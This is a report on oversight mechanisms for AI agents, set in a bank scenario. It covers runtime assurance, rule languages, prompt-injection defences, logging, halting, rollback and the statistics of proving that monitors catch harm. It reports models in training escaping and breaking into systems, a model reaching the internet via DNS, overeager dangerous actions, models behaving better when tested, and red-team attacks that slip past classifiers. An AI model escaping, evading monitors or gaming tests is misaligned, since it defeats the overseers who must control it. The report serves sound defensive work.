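A security drive that Anthropic began in April, before any of the disclosures, gives a better idea of the labour involved. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have permanent access to sensitive systems. Most teams had finished by early summer. If each engineer spent two months on the drive, the total was about 25 years of work, though much of it was unrelated to sandboxes. Anthropic acknowledges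 that the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Confinement suits limits that stay put, such as a list of addresses. A moving machine needs limits that depend on what it is doing, because 20 metres from a wall is safe at walking pace and fatal on a motorway. Runtime assurance deals with this. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In a delivery van driven by a neural network, it would work like this:

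1. The complex controller (the neural network) reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as holding the present speed.
2. A monitor calculates whether a backup controller could still keep the van safe if that command went ahead.
3. If it could, a switch passes the command to the engine and brakes.
4. If it could not, the switch gives control to the backup, which in this van can do nothing except brake in a straight line.
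5. The neural network gets control back once the van is well inside the safe region. Engineers set this threshold further in than the one for taking over, or control would flicker between the two.

This monitor's task is easier than that of monitors that read an agent's tool calls. It only has to check whether braking can still keep the van safe, not whether the neural network is driving well or why it issued a command.

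The arrangement also makes proof easier. Engineers have to verify only the backup, the monitor and the switch, all of which can be small, and can assume that the neural network might do anything the van is physically capable of. They can replace the neural network without redoing the proof, as long as the van, its sensors and the assumed limits stay the same.

### Switching in time

Safety depends on switching to the backup early enough. The complex controller stays in charge while the monitor detects the danger and the switch acts. Whatever the controller does during this delay, the backup must still be able to keep the system safe afterward.

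For a van heading towards a stationary obstacle at a steady speed, the condition is:

distance to obstacle > speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A van travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) might have a delay of half a second and brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It would cover 10 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking, so the monitor would have to trigger the switch at least 43.3 metres from the obstacle. If the engineers forgot the delay and set the trigger at 33.3 metres, the van would still be doing about 39 km/h when it hit the obstacle.

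| Situation | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10.0 m | 33.3 m | 43.3 m |
| Neural network accelerates during the delay, by 3 m/s² | 10.4 m | 38.5 m | 48.9 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 20.0 m | 33.3 m | 53.3 m |
| Wet road, deceleration of 4 m/s² | 10.0 m | 50.0 m | 60.0 m |
| Twice the speed | 20.0 m | 133.3 m | 153.3 m |

The second row is the right one for a dry road, because the proof allows the neural network to do anything, including speeding up at the worst moment. The last row also sets a requirement for the sensors, since a van can't safely travel at 40 metres per second unless it can detect an obstacle 153 metres away.

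If the engineers are cautious and always assume a wet road, the van will brake on a dry road nearly 17 metres earlier than in the first row, or about 0.8 seconds too soon. This will annoy passengers and drivers behind, and a fleet manager may eventually have the system switched off.

### Ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force faced the same trade-off with its fighter pilots, who can lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of where the ground is. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) treats the pilot as the complex controller. A computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

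The designers worked to three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets as part of the job. A system that kept seizing the controls during normal attack runs would itself be dangerous, and pilots would turn it off.

To reduce nuisance activations, the designers made the system wait until the aircraft is closer to the ground than an alert pilot would normally let it come before pulling up. Test flights helped to establish that distance. An alert pilot should therefore rarely notice the system. It can act this late because its recovery, at about five times the force of gravity, needs little room. In the van, stronger brakes would likewise allow a later switch and fewer needless stops, so spending money on the backup can reduce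 false alarms.

An experimental F-16 was flying automatic recoveries in the 1980s, but the Air Force did not begin fielding the system on operational F-16s until 2014. The designers needed better terrain maps and onboard computers, and they had to persuade pilots to accept an autopilot that could overrule them. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. This is unusually direct evidence for an oversight mechanism, because when a pilot is unconscious, there is little doubt that the plane would have crashed without the automatic recovery.

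Aviation authorities now see the same architecture as one way to use machine learning without proving everything about it. The standards body ASTM International covers it in F3269, and the 2021 edition describes how to bound the behaviour of an aircraft system that contains complex functions. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests real-time monitoring and a traditional backup to deal with the risks that remain when nobody can fully explain a learned component. The paper covers AI that assists people or works alongside them and leaves more autonomous AI for later. EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal rules in November 2025.

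The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that stop learning before they are used from those that keep learning in operation. This distinction matters less for a Simplex design than for most others because the proof does not rely on the learned part. An airline or manufacturer would still have to produce certification evidence for the backup, the monitor and the switch.

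### Rules for an office agent

The bank would like something similar, and the backup is the easy part. An aircraft needs a backup that can fly because it cannot stop in mid-air. The bank's agent can usually just put an application on hold, although a half-opened account needs more care.

Defining the safe region is the hard part. For an aircraft, it depends on height, speed, direction and terrain, all of which instruments can measure, and the laws of motion limit how fast any of them can change. Nobody has a similar formula for a task like "handle my email", because whether a message does harm depends on what it means, who reads it and what that person already knows. An agent can also go from safe to causing irreversible harm in a single call, leaving no time for a backup to take over.

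Some parts of the job can be expressed as formulas. The bank can require a successful identity check on record before any account becomes active, or require that documents go only to the address on the application. Rules like these leave most of the agent's behaviour unregulated, but software can enforce them exactly.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing these rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to take. At the bank, the trigger might be a call to activate an account, the condition a missing identity check, and the action a halt. The rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90 percent of the test cases for coding agents. Checking them took milliseconds, an unnoticeable delay in a half-hour application.

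The effort is in writing the rules. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model write them, the rules identified about 87 percent of risky code. That is a useful start, but the system cannot block a risk that nobody has thought to write a rule for, and the bank would have to revise its rules whenever its products changed.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) goes further and redesigns the agent. Its system, CaMeL, protects against hostile instructions hidden in the documents an agent reads. One model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any of those documents. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from them. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. A forged letter might supply a false address, but it could not add a new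 step to the program. A policy could also stop documents from being sent to an address that came from the letter.

CaMeL's protection costs more than AgentSpec's rules. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that includes email and banking, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, against 84 percent for an agent without the protection, and used nearly three times as many tokens. If the bank pays $1,000 a day for its model, the extra tokens would cost about $1,800 a day. If its agent also failed on another 7 percent of applications, staff would have to process 140 more a day. At half an hour each, that is 70 hours of work, or $2,800, which is more than the extra tokens would cost. The bank would get firm protection against documents that contain instructions to its agent, but it could still be deceived by a well-made forged passport that contains no instructions.

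## Recording, stopping and undoing

Some harmful calls will get past the bank's reviewers, monitors and limits. The bank then has to find out what the agent did, stop it from doing more, and repair the damage.

### What a useful record contains

A bare list of tool calls does not show why the agent emailed a document to a particular address. To find out whether the agent misread the application form or took the address from a forged letter, an investigator needs the text the model received before the call. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

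A record detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's work is called a trace. For each call, it should contain:

- the time, and an identifier that links the call to one application
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools
- everything the model received, and any reasoning text it produced
- the call and its result, including the old value of anything that changed
- the monitor's verdict, and the name of anyone who approved the call

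The AI Act requires less than this. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. It does not specify whether a credit-scoring agent's log must contain the model's full input or just one line per decision.

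Under Article 19, also reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so the bank may have to keep them for much longer. It may also want to, because someone whose identity a criminal used to open an account might not find out for a year.

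A log is of little use to the bank if only the provider can read it. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, points out that the provider must also explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

### The price of logging everything

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that full logging is impractical because of the cost of keeping and processing the records. Their example is a hypothetical bank that uses agents to take on new clients and logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They give no figures, but some can be estimated from the example.

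Before each tool call, the model receives the whole history of the application so far. If this history averages 400 kB, or roughly 100,000 tokens, the bank would record 40 GB a day at 100,000 calls a day, and about 7.3 TB in six months. We assume storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month and loading text into a searchable index costs 50 cents per gigabyte. Both are close to the list prices of large cloud companies, although some search services charge several times more.

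| What the bank keeps | Volume once the archive is full | Storage per month | Indexing per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input of every call, for six months | 7.3 TB | $146 | $20 |
| The same text without repeats, for six months | 0.3 TB | $6 | $0.80 |
| Full input of every call, for five years | 73 TB | $1,460 | $20 |

The second row is much smaller because each call resends the text of earlier calls. If that text grows steadily to 800 kB over an application's 50 calls, saving every input takes about 20 MB, even though the last input contains nearly everything in the earlier ones.

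Even the wasteful version in the first row would cost about $27,000 over three years, or roughly 2 percent of the lifetime cost of the bank's monitor, so this bank could easily afford full logging. A provider serving a thousand such banks would pay about $20,000 a day for indexing, which is a large bill, but it could divide the cost among its customers.

Logging should not slow the agent much either. Writing 400 kB to a disk takes a few milliseconds, while a large model takes seconds to respond. To keep a crash from destroying the evidence, the bank could make the agent wait until a second computer confirms that it has saved the record. This might add a tenth of a second per call, or 5 seconds per application. These are estimates, and the bank should measure the delay on its own system.

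Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging at "the right level of detail" and cite network security, where companies learned to record perhaps one packet in a thousand. Sampling works for measuring overall traffic but would work badly for the bank. If 10 calls a day are harmful and the bank logs one call in a thousand, the log would include one harmful call every hundred days on average.

### Reading, protecting and joining the records

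Paying people to read the records costs much more than storing them. The 800 kB history of a single application runs to about 130,000 words, which would take a person nearly nine hours to read. At $40 an hour, that costs about $355, more than storing the entire archive for two months. Software can do much of this reading, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, but investigators then have to check its findings.

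Privacy is a harder problem. In six months, the archive would collect the names, addresses and passport details of some 365,000 applicants. Anyone who can search it can look up a neighbour, and a thief who copies it would have all these details. The bank can replace names with codes and store the key separately, but a clerk investigating a forged passport will still need the original image. The bank must also be able to delete one person's data when the law requires it, which is much easier if each piece of text is stored once than if it is copied across 50 overlapping records. Srikumar and Nguyen want the record format to include, from the start, rules on what to log, who may see it and how long to keep it.

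The records are also split between companies. The bank has the tool calls, the model's provider may have the reasoning text, and the identity database and email service keep their own logs. Since the Act's retention duties cover only logs under a company's own control, every company can comply without any of them having a complete record. Joining the records requires an identifier that is passed along with every request. Without one, investigators have to match records by time. The agent makes about 69 calls a minute, so if two companies' clocks might differ by 5 seconds in either direction, each entry in the other company's log could match about a dozen calls.

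A shared format would make this easier, and OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common ways to record what software does, is developing one. It divides a trace into spans, each describing one operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, for instance, recommends naming the span for a model call after the type of operation and the model requested.

The format keeps changing, though. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One release renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, and another changed how tool-call spans are named. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, which still had no official release on 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

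OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises that tools using version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to a newer version by default. This avoids breaking existing systems, but two tools in the same bank can then record the same kind of data under different names. A search that uses only the new name will miss part of the archive without any error message. The bank can start logging now, but it should record which version each entry follows and budget for translating names between versions.

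### Halting and reaching a safe state

An operating system can end a program in a fraction of a second, but whether the stop is safe depends on the condition in which the program leaves everything else. A system in a safe state can wait as long as necessary without causing further harm, and switching it off often does not put it in that state.

Suppose the bank's agent takes an opening deposit from an applicant's card and then credits the new account. If the agent is halted between these steps, the customer has paid but the account is empty. The requirements for interrupting the agent therefore include a way to pause and cancel at every step.

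A driverless car that shuts down in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle. To reach a safer place, it has to keep sensing, steering and braking, which means that much of the system must keep running. Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

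Ending one program also doesn't stop anything else the agent started, which may include helper agents, a job scheduled for the night or a script on another machine. Cancelling the agent's passwords can stop even programs that nobody knows about, if other systems check the passwords often enough. If each password stays valid for an hour, the faulty update described earlier could let through about 200 more harmful calls after the order to halt. Passwords that last five minutes would cut that to about 17, but the agent would then stop within five minutes whenever the server that issues them broke down.

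A halt may have to last for days. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If the bank's staff took over the 2,000 daily applications at half an hour each, the work would take 1,000 hours and cost $40,000 a day. A bank that no longer has enough staff to do this would have to turn customers away, and its managers would probably hesitate to order a halt.

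### Testing a stop that people rarely use

Chemical plants have long relied on stop functions that may go unused for years. An emergency shutoff valve normally stands open, and if it sticks in that position, nobody notices until a test or an emergency. Engineers estimate the risk with a simple formula:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The failure rate covers only hidden failures. The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any point between tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval.

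Suppose the bank's stop function fails unnoticed once in ten years, a rate of 0.1 per year. If the bank tests it once a year, the average probability that it will not work when needed is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5 percent. Each test halts the agent for real and costs about $620, including $420 in staff time to sort out the interrupted applications and $200 for two hours of an engineer's time.

| Test interval | Average probability of failure on demand | Cost of tests per year |
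|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | $620 |
| One month | 0.4% | $7,440 |
| One week | 0.1% | $32,240 |

Testing the bank's stop button monthly instead of yearly cuts the probability that it will fail when needed to a twelfth. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions, has four grades based on this probability. The stop function would fall within the range for the lowest grade with yearly tests and the second lowest with monthly tests, although the standard has many other requirements.

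The formula is an approximation for small values. For a stop function that nobody tests for ten years, it gives 50 percent, while the exact average is about 37 percent. It also assumes that each test reveals every hidden fault and that engineers repair each one immediately.

Incomplete tests are a bigger problem than the approximation. Suppose a fifth of the possible faults affect only the overnight batch job, and the monthly test covers only the daytime agent. Over three years, the untested faults raise the average probability of failure from 0.4 percent to about 3.3 percent. Testing the daytime agent every week instead would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk is in the batch job.

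A steady failure rate describes software less well than it describes a valve, because software does not wear out. A stop function is more likely to fail because somebody has added a tool that bypasses the gateway or changed a password system. The bank should therefore test it after each relevant change as well as once a month. The tests are part of the mechanism and belong in its budget, because without them the bank cannot know whether the stop function works.

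### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems went wrong, and the company had no procedure for halting it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

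The system was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When trading began, the switch activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

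In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The SEC found several gaps in Knight's controls:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it behaved abnormally.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not block new orders.
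- The main risk monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight did have a relevant record. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

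An automatic stop was also well within Knight's abilities. One of its trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but the company had not extended this protection to the router.

The bank could add the missing comparison with little effort. Its agent should never activate more accounts than there are completed applications, so a program could count both and halt the agent if activations exceed applications. The program would not need a language model or have to judge any single call. It would catch an agent stuck in a loop, but not forged passports.

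### What the market access rule costs

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule when the router failed. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the document that adopted the rule, estimates the average cost for 1,375 firms:

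| | Initial cost per firm | Yearly cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | $51,000 | $47,300 |
| Legal and compliance work | $32,200 | $34,800 |
| Total | $83,200 | $82,100 |

For the whole industry, this came to $114.4 million initially and $112.9 million a year. Maintaining the controls for a year would cost almost as much as setting them up, and over three years maintenance would make up about three-quarters of the total.

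The averages are low because the SEC assumed that 95 percent of firms would only have to upgrade existing systems, at about $39,500 each. A firm starting from nothing would need one and a half people for three months, plus $102,500 of hardware and software, for a total of about $270,000. Several firms and industry groups thought even this was far too low. One estimated that the technology would cost $500,000 to $1 million a year, and another estimated more than $2 million a year.

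The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most firms were already close to compliance. This is a fair defence of the industry total, but it does not help a firm with large systems and few controls set its budget. The SEC based its estimates on discussions with firms and cited no audited costs in its reply. It accepted that the checks would slow orders, reduce liquidity and raise trading costs, but left these effects out of its industry totals.

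More recent estimates are not much more reliable. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) puts the yearly cost for each of 500 firms at about $92,000, made up of 160 hours of work at about $448 an hour and $20,500 for hardware and software. The hardware and software figure is the same as in 2010, which suggests that nobody has measured it again.

Even if the critics were right, the controls would seem cheap compared with Knight's loss, which equalled about four years of the SEC's estimated running costs for all 1,375 firms. But Knight had already spent money on compliance. Its first review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used leftover test data, and it responded mainly by fixing that problem.

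According to the SEC (2013), a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. A second technician could have done it in very little time. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule.

### Three ways to undo an action

Knight's staff also tried to undo the change, but going back to an earlier state helps only if that state was sound. When they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, they exposed the old Power Peg function on those servers and made the problem worse.

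Engineers have three main methods:

- A **snapshot** is a saved copy of files, or of a whole machine, that software can restore later.
- A **transaction** groups several changes so that a database makes either all of them or none. Until the final step, called the commit, the database can discard them.
- A **compensating action** is a new action that offsets an old one, such as a refund after a mistaken payment.

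Snapshots work best when the agent is the only one changing the data, but customers and staff also change the bank's customer database. If the faulty update ran for 21 minutes before the halt, restoring a snapshot from before the fault would undo 73 harmful calls and about 1,385 harmless ones, along with any changes customers and staff had made in the meantime.

Transactions avoid this problem because they keep unfinished changes separate. The bank could hold all the database changes for an application in a draft and make them final only after the last check. But a database can't include another company's email system in its transaction, and once it has committed the changes, undoing them requires one of the other methods.

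That leaves compensating actions for most of the bank's mistakes. Someone has to write and test one for every tool that changes something. If the agent has 20 such tools and each action takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, the work costs $40,000, and every new tool adds $2,000. Compensating actions can also fail halfway, so they must be safe to repeat. Otherwise, if the confirmation of a refund gets lost, a retry could refund the customer twice. They depend on the trace too, since the bank can't restore a customer's old address unless it recorded that address.

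No compensating action can take back an email that a stranger has read, but if the bank holds outgoing emails in a queue, staff can delete the harmful ones before they are sent. The hold has to last longer than the 21 minutes that the bank's requirements allow for detecting a fault, deciding what to do and halting the agent. With a five-minute hold, staff could delete only the most recent emails. The longer hold would add about an hour to an application that needs three emails in sequence.

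### Rollback for AI agents

Researchers have begun to build snapshots into the software that runs agents. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested a prototype that immediately runs an agent's harmless commands, such as listing files, and blocks plainly destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the agent's working folder, and it restores the copy if the command reports an error.

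The prototype restored the folder after all 20 failures that Yan induced, and it blocked all 20 destructive commands. The rollback results are encouraging, but the sample is small. A rollback that worked only 86 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 20 trials.

Yan reports an overhead of 14.5 percent, or about 1.8 seconds per transaction, but the percentage does not match the published timings. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 1.82 seconds, or 39 percent.

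The absolute delay is more useful, because most of it comes from copying the 250 MB folder and hardly depends on the command. It would add little to a ten-minute job, but a command that normally takes a tenth of a second would take almost two seconds. At the same copying speed, a 10 GB folder would add over a minute to each command. Yan notes that the prototype's underlying storage system has its own snapshot function, which could be faster than copying files.

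A more serious limit is that the prototype restores the old files only if a command returns an error. If a command runs successfully but does the wrong thing, the prototype keeps the result and deletes the copy. Most of the bank's harmful calls are of this kind. For example, the database returns no error when the agent activates an account for someone with a forged passport. The bank would have to keep its snapshots until a monitor or a person had judged the result, and a rollback would then erase any work the agent had done in the meantime.

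*DeltaBox* (2026) presents a system that saves and restores an agent's sandbox in milliseconds, so an agent could save its state before every command with hardly any delay. The system is designed for stateful agents, whose later steps depend on what earlier ones left behind.

Even a fast snapshot can restore only what is inside the sandbox. Yan acknowledges that restoring local files cannot "un-send" a request to an outside service, and that future versions will need compensating transactions. For example, if an agent rents a cloud server and a later check fails, the software must tell the cloud company to shut the server down. A programmer's agent does much of its work in local files, so snapshots can protect a large part of it. The bank's agent works almost entirely through outside systems, so the bank would do better to spend its money on compensating transactions and a queue for outgoing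 email.

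## Showing that a mechanism works

The bank's budget for its monitor includes $100,000 for testing whether it works, two-thirds of the cost of building it. The results have to be good enough to persuade someone outside the project, such as a regulator or the bank's own board, that the monitor catches what it should. Whether $100,000 is enough depends mainly on how low a miss rate the bank wants to claim. Showing a lower rate requires testing on more harmful calls, and the agent makes only 10 a day.

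### The rule of three

Suppose the monitor catches every harmful call in a test of n calls. It may still have a small miss rate and have been lucky. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n catches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the p at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance, and treat anything higher as ruled out with 95 percent confidence. When n is large, the answer is close to:

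upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three gives the size of test the bank needs. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of harmful calls, the bank must test it on about 300 of them and find no misses. A claim of under 0.1 percent requires about 3,000. If the monitor misses one call, the tests need about 470 and 4,700 harmful calls instead.

The agent makes 300 harmful calls in a month and 3,000 in ten months, but the bank can use them only if it knows which calls they were. If the monitor misses 10 percent, it passes one harmful call a day, and in the records that call looks like the 99,000 or so harmless ones passed on the same day. Clerks who read passed calls at random, at two minutes each, would spend about 3,300 hours and $132,000 for every miss they found, which is more than the whole proof budget.

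Customers will report some of the misses, such as an account opened in their name. But complaints overrepresent the kinds of harm that customers notice, so they are a poor basis for estimating the miss rate.

Showing that a mechanism works also takes time. Help Net Security reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it validated its safeguards with smaller runs and tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that safety cases and demands for stronger evidence slow model releases.

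### What 52 cases can support

Anthropic had the same shortage when it measured how often auto mode's classifier misses overeager actions. It had only 52 real cases, because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The published miss rate of 17 percent is consistent with 9 misses out of 52.

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with such a result. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), gives 7 to 28 percent here, but it is unreliable for small samples. The Wilson method handles them better and gives roughly 9 to 30 percent. If the classifier had the same true miss rate at the bank, it would let through between about 340 and 1,080 harmful calls a year. Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points would take about 220 cases, and narrowing it to ±1 point about 5,400.

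Harmless calls are much easier to find than harmful ones. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real calls, so its false positive rate of 0.4 percent has a confidence interval of only about 0.3 to 0.5 percent. A company can therefore know quite precisely how often its monitor flags harmless calls, but only roughly how often it misses harmful ones.

The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also find harder to catch. The count of 9 is itself an inference. The first stage's miss rate of 6.6 percent does not match any whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

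### Test miles for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation worked through this problem for driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, estimating their fatality rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone.

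Companies have since found partial answers, including bigger fleets. At the same pace, Waymo's 3,000 robotaxis would cover 275 million miles in five months. But these robotaxis carry passengers, so companies collect much of this evidence after release.

Researchers can also count outcomes that are more common than deaths, such as serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers and found 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, crashes involving human drivers would have killed about 0.6 people over that distance, so it is too short to show much about deaths. Simulators can put a system in dangerous situations more often than road driving does, but this helps only if the simulated drivers and sensors behave like real ones.

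The bank could also count a more common event. Its agent probably opens the wrong customer's file more often than it emails one to a stranger. If the agent opened the wrong file 100 times a day, the bank would have 3,000 cases in a month. It could then measure how well the monitor spots that error, but not how well it spots forged passports.

### Ways to get more evidence

**Synthetic cases.** The quickest way to get 3,000 harmful calls is to write them. At half an hour each and $40 an hour, they would cost $60,000, which fits the bank's budget. Using 1,000 artificial data leaks, Anthropic narrowed the interval around a 5.7 percent miss rate to 4–7 percent. That range applies only to leaks like the ones somebody thought to generate. The cases must also be varied, because a thousand variations on 20 ideas may provide little more information than 20 trials.

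Tests of the agent's own behaviour have a further problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use. In its training guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Engineers can test the current monitor by replaying the records of a real incident. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) includes such tests alongside simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming (attacks by people or models trying to find weaknesses). In a replay of the Hugging Face attack, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into the company's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens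 AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The agents' behaviour in a replay is real, but OpenAI ran this replay itself, with monitors it had already improved using the same incident. A replay also does not test whether staff would stop the agents when the alarm sounds, which they did not do on 27 June.

An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One detection in one trial is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95 percent, so the response time is more informative than the detection itself.

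**Random audits.** OpenAI is still assessing whether its cheap first check detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends a random 5 percent of the traffic that the check does not flag to a more careful automated reviewer. The bank could do the same for $10 a day, at a fifth of a cent per call. If its monitor misses one harmful call a day, the reviewer would receive one of them every 20 days on average, and collecting 30 would take more than a year and a half. The audit would also miss any kind of harm that neither the monitor nor the reviewer can recognise.

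**Planted tests** use the real system and can include the people who respond to it. In Anthropic's 1,053 trials with planted commands, the classifier caught 89 percent, which is enough data to estimate its catch rate for commands of that kind at between 87 and 91 percent. It is uncertain how closely planted cases resemble real danger.

A low-effort version is the canary, a decoy that no legitimate task should touch, such as the record of a customer who does not exist. In October 2026, three US agencies suggested canaries in voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents (covered in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). A canary rarely raises a false alarm, but an agent that never comes across the decoy will not set it off.

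### Outside red teams

People who built a monitor tend to test it against the failures they had in mind when they built it. Outsiders are more likely to try something else. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial of auto mode:

1. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions.
2. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, with recommendations.
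3. Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.
4. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

A developer can pass a test on attacks it has already studied by fixing only those attacks, so the last step, testing on a separate set, matters most. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. For the two sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

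If the miss rate on the separate set also started at 12 percent, it fell to about 8 percent. Out of 1,000 attacks, the classifier would have missed 120 before hardening and 78 afterward (60 of the original 120, plus 18 it had previously caught). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic does not report the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval. It also does not report whether the hardened classifier blocks more harmless calls.

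A perfect score in a second outside test is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4 percent if every repeat of a scenario turns out the same way, since there were then effectively only 72 trials.

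The same models also resisted nearly every attack without auto mode. On average, 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to catch, so the test cannot show how good its classifier is. Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against an older model, and an attacker who refined them against the current models might succeed more often.

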